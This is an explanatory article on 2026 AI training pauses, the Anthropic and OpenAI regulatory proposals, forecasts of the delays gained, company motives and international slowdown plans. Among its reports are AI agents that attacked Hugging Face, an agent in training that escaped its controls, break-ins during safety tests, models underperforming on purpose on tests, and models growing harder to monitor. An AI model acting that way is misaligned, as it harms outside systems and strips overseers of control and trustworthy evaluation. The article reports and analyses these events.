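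On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and largely covers measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

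Trump had also discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, a few days earlier. The United States announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and regular talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The hotline could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, and the talks might lead to further agreements, but neither measure limits what either country may build.

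### What the companies stopped

The companies did stop some work in 2026. The table includes pauses in two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, it attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Length | Stated cause | What continued | Could outsiders check? |
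|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months | The model's hacking abilities | Limited access | Partly, because the release was public |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack | Other training | The dates came from OpenAI |
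| Anthropic, August | Some security tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Break-ins during its tests | Other training | The dates came from Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | No end date announced | An agent in training had escaped its controls | Work on less capable models | The dates came from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | Research and product releases | No |
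| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | To slow recursive self-improvement | Safety and security work with the model | Not yet |

These pauses set the companies back. Brockman said OpenAI had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during one period of security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back.

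But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked somebody or escaped, and so did Anthropic in August. Pinker and LeCun expected this kind of learning from failures, but it isn't foresight. Anthropic's delay of pretraining is a better example. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay. He said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

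Holding back a release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it does less to prevent loss of control than it may seem to, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a second internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its risk assessment of this model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably be the first to build a machine with general human abilities if it did not also pause internal work while its competitors slowed down.

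### Had Anthropic already disclosed the delay?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, argues that Amodei's November 30 announcement of the pretraining delay was old news because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on October 26, in the prospectus for its share sale.

This is very probably right. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a news-agency report on the prospectus, also says that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect it against theft. The stage of training, the rough length of the delay and the main reason all match.

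The two accounts differ on the reasons for the delay and its timing. Amodei gave better alignment as a second reason, while NDTV's report mentions only theft. The report also describes the training as already paused in October, but Amodei said that it had been due to start in November. If both describe the same training run, Anthropic had decided on the delay by October but the delay had not yet begun.

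The prospectus makes the delay more believable because a company can get into legal trouble for making false statements to investors. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But investors read about the delay as a risk to revenue, and the public read about it five weeks later as evidence of responsibility, which is less flattering to Anthropic.

Outsiders cannot confirm the dates from either document, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another answered that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

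Outside evaluators could settle the matter if Anthropic showed them its plans and let them publish what they found. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone will check the 14-day rule or publish a record of which projects used a new model. The criticism is fair, but the problem is easier to fix than most in AI safety.

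### How much time the pauses gain

On December 1, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for two milestones. The first is an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers and could fully automate AI research, and the second is a more capable system that could do nearly all white-collar work.

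| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland gives a single estimate for the pretraining delay, which covers "dangerous capabilities" in general. He thinks it is slightly too low.

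A six-week delay gains so little time because research continues. When the run starts in January, it will benefit from anything the researchers have learned since November. Until then, they lack only the extra help the new model would have given them. Suppose the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the old one. Six weeks without it would then set research back by 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. AI Futures uses a more complicated forecasting model, but this example shows how the effect could be so small.

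The 14-day rule causes more delay because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic had to build two more models before reaching a milestone, and wait 14 days before using each one, it would arrive up to four weeks late. With the longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the delay would be two to three months for one model and four to six months for two. Actual delays should be somewhat shorter, because researchers would keep working with the older model while they waited.

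These estimates are very uncertain. Each is the median of a wide range of results, and nobody can test the model against a real case of automated AI research, because there hasn't been one. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer waiting period, AI Futures generously assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some of the waiting by improving its models in smaller steps.

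Delaying Anthropic also does not necessarily delay the first such system anywhere by the same amount. If Anthropic waited two extra weeks and a rival was one week behind, the world would reach the milestone only one week later.

The pauses also have to be weighed against METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that the published report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. At twice the old speed, a company could stop all work for six weeks and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to, and Anthropic is delaying only one part of its work.

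The delay may be more useful than the estimates suggest if people spend the time well. Roger Dearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. A six-week delay would be worth more if a company used it to solve a security problem than if it just waited. AI Futures also values the 14-day rule as practice, since companies that have never paused may do it badly when more depends on it.

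### Two proposals on one day

In his November essay, Amodei argued that much of what Anthropic was doing voluntarily should become law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. A government agency or organizations it licensed would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.

The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make it much longer. The government could also stop companies from training or using models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. This would give the agency power over public releases and also over work inside the laboratories, where recursive self-improvement would take place.

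Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model was safe enough. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he expects its judgments to be contested because no one can yet measure the risk well. AI Futures would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector who counts chips does not have to determine whether a model is hiding something. But researchers who find more efficient techniques can make more progress with the same chips.

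Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argued for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. For the first limit, OpenAI thinks the test should focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

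OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before seeing each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual words probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every actual word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model would have a lower perplexity, perhaps 8.

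Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has some advantages as a shared measure. It is a single number, and it might be harder for a model to underperform on purpose when testers read its probabilities directly than when they ask it questions. But perplexity does not measure what a model can do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out a task without making it better at predicting text. No particular perplexity corresponds to being, say, twice as clever as a person, so OpenAI could not use perplexity alone to set the limit it wants. Companies would also all have to use the same text and keep it out of training. OpenAI says that companies should use perplexity alongside other tests, and it has begun publishing its own scores.

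Tech Trenches objects that the proposal contains no numerical limit, no timetable and no body to enforce it. The proposal is vaguer about enforcement than OpenAI's 2023 suggestion, which included an international agency to back the yearly limit. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and admitted that supporting limits did not come naturally to him, in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

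OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and it wanted every frontier company to promise the same. Companies usually say less than this, and OpenAI's September pause gives the statement some credibility. But the promise applies only if OpenAI believes it is about to lose control, so a company misled by its tests could break it without knowing. Even a company that knew the danger would have to decide how much risk of losing control counted as surrendering it, and OpenAI gave no figure.

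### Motives and rivals

Critics also suspect that the warnings are good for business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, after it raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches lists earlier warnings that came around the time of product launches or fundraising, and argues that strict rules would help a rich company because smaller competitors would find it harder to afford compliance.

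The share price is weak evidence. Tech Trenches itself notes that a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The price was also recovering from a fall the week before, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Still, investors did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. An AI company makes so many announcements that almost any warning will come shortly before or after one of them.

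Anthropic's private lobbying is harder to dismiss. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that, according to Politico, Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic had by then said it would revise the part about state laws, so the criticism may have changed his mind. But a government that had to prove an imminent disaster in court would struggle to slow a company down as a precaution.

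Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company in that position can postpone a release for a few weeks but would soon suffer if it stopped releasing models.

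In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's main business plan was recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also thought Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. The 14-day rule, announced a month later, shows that this was slightly too pessimistic. But Anthropic has told investors that it needs the same process Amodei is asking Congress to slow down. The company also said in the prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A law that slowed every company would let Anthropic act on that worry without falling behind, so its commercial interest and its stated concern may both be genuine.

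AI companies continued to release models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on November 9. Google released four new versions of its Gemini model in a few months. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told an interviewer that being at the frontier was "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He said AI was increasingly helping Google improve its models, and people would continue to oversee the process. The report appeared on November 30, the same day as the two proposals, but he was not replying to them.

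A company that releases a new product may still be taking the danger seriously, since the product may be safer than the one it replaces. But each successful release makes waiting more expensive for competitors. If Google gains customers while Anthropic holds back, Anthropic's directors will have a commercial reason to stop waiting.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that careful choices can make the risks very small.

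Dearnaley uses numbers to argue against one company stopping alone. In the example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a competitor does, so if Anthropic stops, only the 60 percent chance remains. The figures are only illustrations, and every company can believe that it is the one with the 80 percent chance.

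AI Futures proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the Americans were serious, and the two countries could try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

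The two sides therefore disagree more about how long safety research will take than about China, since neither would let China win a race. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will require many years of slower development, not just one or two. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On that figure, the United States could not slow down for many years by itself without losing its lead, and even a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If Lifland is right about safety research, national laws alone will not be enough to get the risk very low.

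However, China might suspect that American laboratories were still working in secret during an American pause, just as Soviet officials doubted that the United States had ended its germ weapons program. A pause would be more convincing if inspectors could confirm it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned some kinds of AI research. Because the members would not trust one another, much of the plan is about verification. Governments would find existing specialized chips and monitor how people used them. The rules would take effect in stages, and people could keep using today's AI.

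The proposed AI agreement resembles the treaty that phased out CFCs more closely than either company's proposal does, because it has definite limits and a way to look for cheating. But CFC producers had substitutes to sell, and scientists could detect violations by sampling the air. The AI agreement would require the two strongest countries in the field to give up a technology that both consider vital, and to accept inspections. The limits might fail if a country hid enough chips or if researchers learned to do more with fewer. So far, the two governments have agreed only to the hotline and further talks.

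AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* allows that it may be good to start with American rules and leave the international agreement for later. That would be easier politically, and working rules at home could make an American offer to China more believable. But unless other countries joined, American rules would not produce the years of delay Lifland considers necessary.

### Congress after the elections

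In the November elections, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January. Amodei's critics on the left want more than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The new majority's leaders promised comprehensive legislation but had not decided what it would contain by late November. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants a special committee on AI, admitted people had the impression "we haven't done anything". Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, opposed a new committee but hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

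AP expects Democrats to struggle, because laws take a long time to pass and the technology changes quickly. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. The new members take their seats in January, when Anthropic plans to begin its delayed training run.
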